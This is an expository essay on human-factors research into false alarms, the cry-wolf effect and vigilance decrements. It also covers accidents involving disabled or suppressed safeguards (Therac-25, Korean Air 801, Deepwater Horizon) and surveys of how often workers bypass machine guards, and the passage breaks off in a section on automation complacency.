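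Matching is a strange policy when people can't tell real alarms from false ones. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms catches only a quarter of the real dangers, and still wastes most of the effort if most alarms are false. They should answer every alarm if they think catching the real dangers is worth the trouble, and none otherwise.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked at a wider range of reliability. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the product. For every student, the system detected 80% of faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. The students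 first practised on 100 containers, then saw the system's true error rates.

By the second half of the experiment, students in the group for which 10% of alarms were real answered only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of them. On average, students seemed to match their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, but individual students behaved quite differently. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them.

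Ignoring the alarms was sensible under the rules of the experiment. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so missing a faulty container lost no more points than reworking a good one. Students who ignored alarms also had more time for the arithmetic. Real safeguards usually protect against something much worse than a wasted response, so the exact percentages are hard to apply to a road or a cockpit. But people in those settings also notice how reliable an alarm is and adjust to it, though not always in the way that serves them best.

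Unlike the first experiment, the second let students check an alarm against other data before deciding, which greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. A third experiment found the same reduction even when checking took more effort, but in a fourth, which added another task, the workload affected the result. So a person with time to check can tolerate many false alarms, but the safety driver in Tempe didn't have that time.

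### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying, and a driver who looks at a phone because no warning has sounded is relying on the system.

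In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its silence is still good evidence that there is no fire.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave that way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

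Students whose alarm often missed failures trusted it completely when it did sound, responding in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were slower than students with no alarm (0.91 seconds) and less accurate at telling failures from normal readings.

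False alarms also reduced reliance. The joystick scores covered only the seconds before any alarm or failure, when students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure could have ignored the gauge entirely. They evidently kept checking it, because their tracking was much worse than that of students with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose faith in the whole system, even when it is silent. They also suggest that so many interruptions are disruptive in themselves.

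The experiment was small, with about eight students per group, and its false alarm rate of 80% is extreme. More than half of the alarms were real, but only because failures were so common; the alarm was barely more likely to sound during a failure than without one. In the earlier example, only 1% of alarms were real, yet the alarm was 99 times more likely to sound when there was danger than when there wasn't. People may respond mainly to how often an alarm is real, whereas its value depends on how much new information it gives them.

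### False alarms that do little harm

The cry-wolf effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, analysed radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones or to respond late. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

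The comparison covers only five facilities, which may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with Manzey and colleagues' finding about checking. Controllers actively follow the traffic on their screens rather than wait for an alarm, so they can judge an alert against what they already know.

Whether a false alarm makes sense also matters. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator with different collision warnings. For two of the groups, only 5 of the 17 warnings came in situations that required action. The other 12 came at understandable moments for one group, such as when a parked vehicle manoeuvred or a car ahead slowed to turn, and at apparently random times for the other.

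Drivers braked after 82% of the understandable warnings and 35% of the random ones. Some of that gap is due to the traffic, which gave the first group something to brake for. The later dangers are a better comparison because every driver met the same ones. Drivers who had received understandable but unnecessary warnings braked more often at these dangers than drivers whose system had been right every time. Those who had received random warnings slowed down no more than drivers with no warning system. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 for the understandable warnings, 3.3 for the perfect system and 2.5 for the random one.

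Among drivers doing a distracting touchscreen task, those with any warning system, even the random one, took their foot off the accelerator sooner than those without one. But in the most sudden emergency, no system made a measurable difference.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers dashcam clips and measured how quickly they spotted hazards. A warning tone that sometimes failed to sound but never sounded falsely helped. When it sounded half a second before the hazard, drivers spotted the hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner. In a second experiment with false alarms, the tone gave no benefit, whether it was right 80% or 50% of the time. Hazards were also less common in the second experiment, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference. The drivers had nothing to do but watch the clips, and they were already about 93%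 accurate, which left little room for a warning to help.

Song and Wolfe point out that several studies that found little harm used eight or fewer false alarms per session, while theirs used at least 20. They also cite analyses of police reports in which forward collision warnings reduced crash rates. Warnings on real roads are infrequent. In a field test cited by Lees and Lee, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles and had a false alarm about once every 220 miles. An imperfect warning can evidently be worth having if it doesn't go off too often, perhaps most of all for someone who isn't watching the road.

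### The case for suppression

One good reason to suppress some safeguards is that needless hard braking is dangerous. Rear-end collisions made up about 22% of US crashes in 2005, according to Lees and Lee, and most happen when drivers follow too closely or look away from the road. A needless hard stop is most dangerous when one of those drivers is following. This reasoning rests on how crashes happen, not on a count of crashes caused by false braking, but the mechanism is clear enough that a developer would be wrong to ignore it.

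False alarms in aviation can also affect air traffic controllers. Swets and colleagues note that a single plane circling the field because of a wind-shear alarm can put controllers at a busy airport under extra strain for several hours. They also report that the FAA, the US aviation safety regulator, once ordered collision-warning devices on commercial airliners shut down because they seriously distracted pilots and controllers.

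The other argument is that people ignore alarms they don't believe, so those alarms don't protect them. Dixon and colleagues' experiment supports this, since students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than students with none. But the argument is about warnings, and an automatic brake stops the car whether or not the driver believes it, so false alarms don't weaken its protection in the same way. They are still a drawback, which the developer has to weigh against the accidents the brake prevents.

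### The decision to switch off

Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose the same detector is now connected to an automatic brake and faces the same 10,000 situations, one of which involves real danger. A false stop does 1 unit of harm, counting annoyance, delay and the occasional minor crash. An accident that nobody prevents does 5,000 units. Let *m* be the probability that the human misses the danger.

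With the safeguard on, there are about 100 false stops. The brake also fails to catch 1% of dangers, and in those cases the human has to:

cost of keeping it = 100 × 1 + 0.01 × *m* × 5,000 = 100 + 50*m*

With the safeguard off, there are no false stops and everything depends on the human:

cost of removing it = 5,000*m*

Removal is cheaper only if *m* is below about 2%.

| Chance that the human misses the danger (*m*) | Cost with the safeguard | Cost without it |
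|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.5 | 50 |
| 2% | 101 | 100 |
| 10% | 105 | 500 |
| 50% | 125 | 2,500 |

A developer who assumes that the monitor will miss 1% of dangers can therefore reasonably conclude that switching the brake off will halve the expected cost. But if the monitor actually misses half of the dangers, switching the brake off makes the system 20 times as costly.

The threshold formula gives the same answer. With a human standing by, the expected loss from a miss by the brake is 5,000*m* rather than 5,000, because the human may still catch the danger. The best threshold *L* is then about 2/*m*. If *m* is 1%, the brake should act only on evidence at least 200 times as likely in danger as in safety. This detector's alarms are too weak, because they are only 99 times as likely. If *m* is 50%, evidence four times as likely is enough. The brake therefore looks less useful to a developer who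 has more faith in the human monitor.

Removing the brake can save at most 100 units, even with a perfect monitor, but it can lose thousands. If the developer is nearly certain that *m* is 1% but allows some chance that it is really 50%, keeping the brake is the better choice once that chance exceeds about 1 in 48. Few developers could justify being sure enough of another person's attention to put the chance below that.

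The 1% estimate used to justify the removal might be fair for an alert driver who is steering, braking and checking the mirrors. But *m* rises once the automated system does the driving and the person only monitors it. Although the Tempe safety driver's record doesn't give a general value for *m*, it is hard to reconcile with one below 2%.

Developers are slow to discover the mistake from experience. While the brake is on, they see about 100 false stops for every real danger. Removing it ends the false stops immediately, and even if the monitor misses half of all dangers, the chance of no accident in the next 10,000 situations is better than even. To show with 95% confidence that *m*, the share of dangers the monitor misses, is below 2%, a developer would need to see the monitor handle about 150 real dangers without missing any. At one danger per 10,000 situations, that takes about 1.5 million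 situations, and the monitor would have to stay equally alert throughout.

Developers have options between leaving a protection fully on and switching it off. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision maker can set two or three thresholds on the same evidence and attach a different action to each. A car could sound a warning on weak evidence, slow gently on stronger evidence and brake hard only when a collision is very likely. Uber's action suppression was also an intermediate measure, but it delayed the warning as well as the braking, even though a false warning would have done much less harm than a false stop.

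## Bypassed safeguards in industry, medicine and aviation

Others had weakened a safeguard and left a person to make up for it before Uber's engineers did. A Canadian manufacturer did this with a radiation machine in the 1980s, and the FAA did it with a low-altitude warning in the 1990s. According to a technician on the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig's managers did it with the general alarm. People died in all three cases, but the missing safeguard was close to being the main cause only in the case of the radiation machine.

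### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) described six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that killed or seriously injured patients. No official body investigated the accidents, as Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*, so the account she and Turner pieced together from public documents has become the standard one.

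The beam was safe only if the collimator, the part that shapes it, was in the right position. According to lecture slides from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software instead of hardware interlocks to check this. AECL's initial safety analysis did not cover the software.

The slides also show how the check could fail. The software checked the collimator only if a counter was above zero, and each pass through the setup test added one to that counter. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. If the collimator was in the wrong place at that moment, the beam could reach the patient without being properly weakened or spread out. Someone testing the machine a hundred times might never have seen this. A switch wired directly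 to the collimator would not have depended on the counter.

According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators later linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Accident histories rarely offer such a direct comparison to show the value of hardware safeguards.

With the interlocks gone, the operator was the last defence but had little information for deciding when to stop the machine. *The Operator Interface*, a part of Leveson and Turner's account, describes cryptic error messages, some of them little more than the word "malfunction". After a less serious error the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The Hebrew University slides describe operators pressing the key automatically when there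 was trouble, and mention a treatment room where the video camera was not connected.

Leveson and Turner attributed the overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's poor software engineering, with operator error contributing to some. The missing interlocks allowed the software errors to harm patients but did not cause those errors. AECL had left the interlocks out when it designed the machine, so hospital staff had not bypassed anything.

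In February 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit for the Therac-25 that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner described it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults, which the machine had lacked. But thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

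### Korean Air flight 801

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA had a system at Guam that compared each aircraft's altitude with a terrain database and alerted the air traffic controller if the aircraft was too low, so the controller could warn the crew.

The warning system originally covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the FAA then installed software that suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles. That left a ring one mile wide at the outer edge, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway. FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce false alarms. When the NTSB asked for documents explaining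 the change, the FAA could not give the specific reasons for it.

The controllers had to notice a low aircraft on their radar screens themselves. That night, while a colleague was on a break, one controller was covering three radar positions. He handed the flight over to the airport tower but remained responsible for following it on radar. He told investigators that he did not follow it because he had other duties. A second, simpler warning system was still working on another display, but it gave only a visual alert, which appeared about six seconds before the crash.

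According to the FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, the full system would have given 64 seconds of warning. That would have been enough time for the controller to act, but the crew had already switched to the tower's frequency, so the radar controller would have had to call the tower, which would then have had to call the aircraft.

The crew also had warnings from the cockpit's ground proximity system, which called out the aircraft's height several times and then warned of its rate of descent, to which the first officer replied "sink rate okay". The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain had broken off the approach 12 seconds before impact, when the system announced that the aircraft had reached its minimum height. A message from a controller almost a minute earlier might have prompted a tired crew to act when the automatic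 voice did not.

The NTSB named the crew's conduct as the probable cause. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had not adequately checked what he was doing. It listed the suppressed warning and the FAA's poor management of the system as contributing factors.

### The Deepwater Horizon's general alarm

On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico enveloped the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the rig's managers had kept its general alarm "inhibited". WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reported that the system still monitored for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas and displayed the results on a computer, but that its sirens and lights were off. Someone therefore had to see the reading and decide to wake the crew.

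According to WBUR's account of the testimony, Williams asked about the setting in 2009 and learned that the company did not want false alarms disturbing people in the middle of the night. This was a reasonable concern, because exhausted workers are also dangerous on a rig. Williams also testified that he reported the setting to his supervisors, who said they had orders to keep it that way, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

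Fox News' *Rig Worker* reported that the general alarm did not go off by itself on the night of the explosion and that workers raised the alarm over the loudspeakers. Williams believed that a fully working alarm system would probably have sounded before the explosion.

The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed this. It produced statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, and an April inspection report that found no gas detectors inhibited except those under service. But the inspection result does not contradict Williams, because detectors can work even when the siren they are meant to trigger does not sound.

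The presidential commission on the disaster traced the blowout to the cement at the bottom of the well, which failed to hold back the oil and gas, and to a pressure test that the crew misread. The general alarm could not have stopped the flow. At best, it would have given people more time to get away from the danger or shut down equipment that might ignite the gas, though it is hard to say how much more.

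### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

The alarms at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales were on, but there were far too many. On July 24, 1994, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no way out, and eventually escaped through the relief system and exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators in the control room received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which engineers call an alarm flood.

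Nobody can investigate a new problem every 2.4 seconds, so most of these alarms were about as useful to the operators as if they had been switched off. The summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the number of alarms among the factors that made the operators less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, displays that gave no overview of the process, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

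Milford Haven qualifies the lesson of the other three accidents. Removing useless alarms from a control room makes it safer, because operators can then see the ones that matter. Some reduction in false alarms was probably sensible at Guam too, but the FAA was wrong to suppress nearly all the warnings, including those for the approach to the runway.

### How often workers bypass machine guards

The best figures on everyday bypassing come from a study of metalworking firms that Germany's statutory accident insurers ran between 2003 and 2005. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires from that study. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently bypassed 14% of safeguards and temporarily bypassed another 23%.

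According to the insurers' full report, about two thirds of the respondents were labour inspectors or company safety specialists. The safety specialists, who know their own companies best but may also want them to look good, put the total at just under a third. These figures are informed estimates rather than counts. DGUV, the umbrella body that the insurers are now part of, presented the combined 37% in a press release as a share of machines, but it is a share of safeguards, and one machine can have several.

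In the second part of the study, inspectors recorded 202 actual bypasses that they found on visits or that staff pointed out. They also asked operators what they gained from the bypasses. About a quarter said that the work went faster. Many wanted a better view of what the machine was doing, and about 9% said that they could not do the job otherwise. For 30% to 40% of the machines whose safeguards workers had bypassed for setup or automatic running, no safe alternative existed.

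The answers on the general questionnaire were similar. Of the reasons given for bypassing safeguards, 43% concerned saving time, working under time pressure or raising output. Convenience was also a common reason, and attitudes to danger were mentioned less often. False alarms hardly feature in these results. A guard door rarely gives one, but it is in the way whenever someone needs to reach behind it.

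The operators who worked with bypassed safeguards rated the danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe at the machine. The researchers treated the inspectors' ratings as close to the truth, which seems reasonable but is an assumption. If it is correct, the operators underestimated the danger and saw little need for the care that was supposed to compensate for the missing guard.

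The workers' companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of the cases and expected it in about 14%. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the safeguard, and in ten, the machine came with a means of doing so, such as a key or a code. Of the machines, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery was not the cause.

The insurers repeated the survey across more industries between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard (10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks). The tasks they named most often were fixing faults (63%), setup and adjustment (52%) and repair (51%). Just over half knew of a bypass at their company that a superior had been aware of.

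Respondents reported the most bypassing for movable guards, such as doors with interlocks. About 45% said workers bypassed them frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices, which interfere less with the work.

### How a temporary bypass becomes permanent

The FAA intended its change at Guam as a stopgap. It stayed in force for two and a half years before the crash:

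| Date | What happened to the warning system |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The FAA installs the system with full coverage |
| March 1993 | FAA technicians develop software to suppress most warnings |
| February 1995 | The software goes into operation |
| July 1995 | FAA evaluators note the suppression but require no action |
| April 1996 | New software goes into operation with the same suppression |
| April 1997 | FAA evaluators do not mention it |
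| August 6, 1997 | Flight 801 crashes |
| August 23, 1997 | The FAA restores full coverage |

No one in this sequence decided to make the suppression permanent. The evaluators in 1995 recorded it only as an "informational" item because, according to an FAA representative, they had no established policy to apply. A new digital terrain map was on order at the time, but its delivery had slipped from April to August. The 1996 software then copied the old setting. This made a requested exception the system's normal behavior, and restoring the warnings would then have required someone to ask why they were missing.

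After the crash, the FAA restored the system in only 17 days. It adjusted the software to produce fewer false alarms, and controllers then received about 18 a day. Uber and Volvo solved their radar conflict within months of the Tempe crash. In both cases, the earlier workaround had removed the pressure to find a better solution.

The German study found the same pattern in factories. Bypassing a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and workers could quickly undo more than 90% of the bypasses. But when they had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed in more than two thirds of cases after the machine returned to automatic running. Workers who expect another jam later that day have little reason to restore the safeguard.

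Working without an accident then makes the bypass seem safe. The researchers describe how "nothing has happened a thousand times" becomes "nothing ever happens". A permanent bypass also endangers people who had no part in it. In 5% of the cases, the operator did not know that a safeguard on the machine had been bypassed.

### Rules for managing bypasses

Staff in process industries such as oil refining and chemicals sometimes have to bypass a safeguard, for instance to test a sensor. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries, requires a company to use compensating measures while such a system is out of action, set a maximum duration for the bypass and keep a log. A compensating measure might be a second instrument, a lower operating pressure or a person with instructions to watch one reading and shut the plant down at a stated value. The last of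 these still relies on a human monitor, but gives that person a defined task for a limited time.

The time limit matters because the risk grows the longer a bypass lasts. If a plant has ten dangerous situations a year, an eight-hour bypass has slightly less than a 1% chance of coinciding with one. A bypass that is forgotten for a year will coincide with about ten.

The American standard ISA-18.2 lets an operator "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited period before it comes back automatically. Someone has to act to keep it off longer, whereas a silenced alarm usually stays off until someone restores it. The FAA's rule for Guam also allowed staff to suppress low-altitude warnings temporarily for operational reasons and asked them to send in a brief written report. The NTSB's description of the rule mentions neither an expiry date nor a replacement for the warning.

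Companies also limit the number of alarms so that operators have less reason to silence them. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, rates an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 defines the start of an alarm flood as ten alarms in ten minutes, and the rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that. At Guam, 18 false alarms a day remained after the FAA repaired the system. That is one every 80 minutes, a low rate by refinery standards, though controllers have a different job from refinery operators.

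There is little evidence that such rules prevent accidents. One test comes from Germany, but it involved a campaign about machine guards rather than rules for refineries. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes how, after the 2006 study, the insurers produced checklists and examples of good machine design, trained inspectors and worked to change the standards. In the later survey, 57% of respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade, and 19% believed it had increased.

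The fall from 37% to 27% is misleading because the first figure covers safeguards in metalworking and the second covers machines in all industries. For wood and metal companies, the closest match to the original sample, the later figure was 39.6%. That figure is a share of machines and includes woodworking, so the situation may have improved somewhat, but it gives no sign of a large decline.

Managers' attitudes may matter more than any document. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected where superiors tolerated bypassing, against 22.9% elsewhere. The gap was proportionally wider for permanent bypasses, at 10.9% against 5.7%. Accidents due to bypassing were also about twice as common (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV takes these differences as evidence that management has a huge influence. However, causation could partly run the other way for accidents, since an accident is likely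 to alert a superior that someone has bypassed a guard.

### The bypasses that end well

Accident reports are a biased sample of bypasses, because nobody writes an investigation report about the ones that do no harm. At Guam, for example, the FAA's decision to suppress the warning would have looked like a success on most days between February 1995 and the crash. Even at the reduced rate of 18 false alarms a day, it would have spared controllers around 16,000 of them in that time.

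PBS's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* repeated the law professor Richard Nagareda's comments about hindsight in the Deepwater Horizon lawsuits. He said that once a plaintiff can point to something the company could have done, it becomes easy to suggest that the disaster must have been preventable.

To find out how dangerous bypassing is, one needs to know how common it is where nothing went wrong. Let *b* be the share of machines with a bypassed safeguard and *a* the share of accidents that happen on those machines. If all the machines get equal use, the accident rate on the bypassed ones, compared with the rest, is

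relative risk = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*b*(1 − *a*)]

The share of machine accidents that involve a bypassed safeguard has to be compared with the share of all machines that have one. If both were 27%, the relative risk would be 1, meaning the bypasses made no difference. If the share of accidents were 50% instead, machines with a bypassed safeguard would have 2.7 times the accident risk of other machines, and at 80% they would have about 11 times the risk.

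The surveys give a rough value for *b*, which accident reports can't, but they don't give *a*. The insurers' statistics don't give *a* either, because in 2006 they had no code for bypassing. Between 1996 and 2000, the insurers recorded 676,690 non-fatal machine accidents, 41% of them while someone was operating or controlling the machine. The researchers suspected that the accidents due to bypassing were in that 41%, but could not narrow it down further. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed safeguards, but without a code for them, this figure is probably an estimate too.

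Experts in the first survey thought that bypassing caused nearly a quarter of accidents. If that is right, and workers have bypassed the safeguards on 37% of the equipment, then bypassing roughly doubles a machine's accident rate. This is only a rough guess, because both inputs are estimates by the same people, but it is consistent with what workers experience. The doubled risk is still small, so a person could work for years at a bypassed machine without seeing an accident.

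The 202 inspected cases come closer to direct evidence. About 20% of the machines had been involved in an accident (27) or a near miss (13). But the researchers could not attribute all the accidents to the bypass, and they had no comparable group of machines with intact guards.

The inspectors' sample is also biased. Inspectors could easily see a missing guard but might overlook a software change. They were also more likely to come across a bypass that had been in place for months than one that lasted ten minutes. This may be why most of the bypasses they found had become permanent, although respondents to the general questionnaire thought temporary ones were more common.

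Surveys of factory guards are even less informative about rare disasters. A missing guard on a lathe endangers one or two people at a time, and injuries are frequent enough for insurers to count. Switching off a warning system at an airport can kill hundreds of people, but perhaps only once in decades, so no survey of past accidents could measure the risk. Analyzing how the remaining protections could fail is a better way to judge such a risk than relying on a record of years without an accident.

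## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

When a human monitor replaces a safeguard, safety depends on how often that person misses the danger. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s and have found that monitoring fails in several ways, which have different causes and call for different remedies. Accident reports and news articles tend not to distinguish between them.

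A warehouse guard with a camera feed and a motion detector can miss an intruder in several ways. The guard might stare at the feed for an hour and then overlook the intruder. This is a vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. It doesn't require automation, and lookouts on sailing ships had the same problem. If the guard does paperwork instead of watching the feed because the detector has always worked, that is automation complacency. If the guard sees a shape on the screen but dismisses it because the detector didn't go off, that is automation bias. Shorter shifts should help against a vigilance decrement but do little about automation bias, which can appear in the first minute of a shift.

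### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth studied this question with a deliberately dull task and published the results in 1948. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one equal step per second, and reported when it skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half hour, so roughly one movement in every 100 to 150 was a skip.

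*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Performance also rose sharply after a telephone message, one hour in, encouraged participants to try harder. But telling them to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, concludes that interruptions and feedback help but urging people to pay attention does not. The telephone message both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder, so it probably worked because of the interruption.

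*The vigilance decrement* reproduces curves from three laboratories in which observers detected between about 67% and 85% of signals at first, and between just over 50% and 75% after 80 to 120 minutes. Bainbridge's verdict that such monitoring is impossible is stronger than these results support. A monitor who misses up to half of the dangers can't replace an emergency brake, but is still worth having as an extra layer of protection. Observers also missed many signals from the start, and limiting shift length wouldn't prevent those misses.

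In some experiments, performance declined little or not at all over time. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but their performance hardly declined. Harry Jerison, however, used three displays and found a steep decline that began with the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the evidence on complex displays unclear, which is a problem because most real monitoring jobs involve them.

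Psychologists also disagree about what gets worse. In terms of signal detection theory, observers might become less able to tell signals from non-signals, or they might demand stronger evidence before they report one. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers demanded more evidence, although detections did not decline over time in their own experiment. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that same year that observers became less sensitive. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of signals from 2% to 36% and sided with Broadbent and Gregory. Their observers stayed equally sensitive but became more cautious, especially when signals were rare.

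Becoming more cautious may be sensible. The threshold formula for automatic detectors implies that an observer who expects one event in 10 to be a signal, then learns that the true rate is one in 150, should demand evidence about 17 times as strong. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that participants learn the true rate as they go along, and that they lose sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast pace.

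People may also look away or daydream, a possibility that Jerison and a colleague raised in 1963 and *The vigilance decrement* takes seriously. While they do, they report no signals and raise no false alarms, and the usual statistics can't easily distinguish this from a change in caution combined with a loss of sensitivity. The distinction matters for a safety driver because better incentives might make a cautious observer less cautious, but they help a driver who is looking at a phone only if they get the driver to put it away.

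### Rare targets in plain view

A signal on Mackworth's clock was gone in a second. Airport screeners and radiologists also miss rare targets, even though, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in front of them until they choose to move on.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls this fourfold increase a very robust effect that later experiments reproduced even with simple searches, such as finding a T among Ls.

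Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts do the same at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed about 12%. Experts read the same mammograms both times, so the rarity of cancer is the most likely reason for the difference, though radiologists may also try harder in a special session than on a normal working day.

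One explanation is that people stop searching too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that when targets are rare, observers inspect less of the image before they answer that nothing is there. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes this for moving displays and attributes the misses to how closely an item must resemble the target before the observer responds to it. Rarity also had only a small effect in that experiment, where participants found 48.4% of moderately common targets and 43.5% of rare ones.

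Some of the misses may be accidental keypresses. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row get fast at it and sometimes press the key before they can stop themselves. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared when participants could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in a more realistic baggage task, even with corrections allowed. The radiologists in the hospital study were not racing through a keypress task, so accidental keypresses are unlikely to explain their misses.

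The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

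A person who approves an AI agent's actions is more like a baggage screener than one of Mackworth's observers, because a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. A safety driver, who has only a limited time to notice a danger on the road, is closer to Mackworth's observers.

### When a machine is already doing the job

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who were backing up a machine, whereas people in the experiments so far had to find the signals themselves. In a simplified flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed one. For some participants, the system caught a constant 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched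 between those two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable system. Overall, the constant group caught about a third of the malfunctions the automation missed, while the variable group caught about four fifths. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

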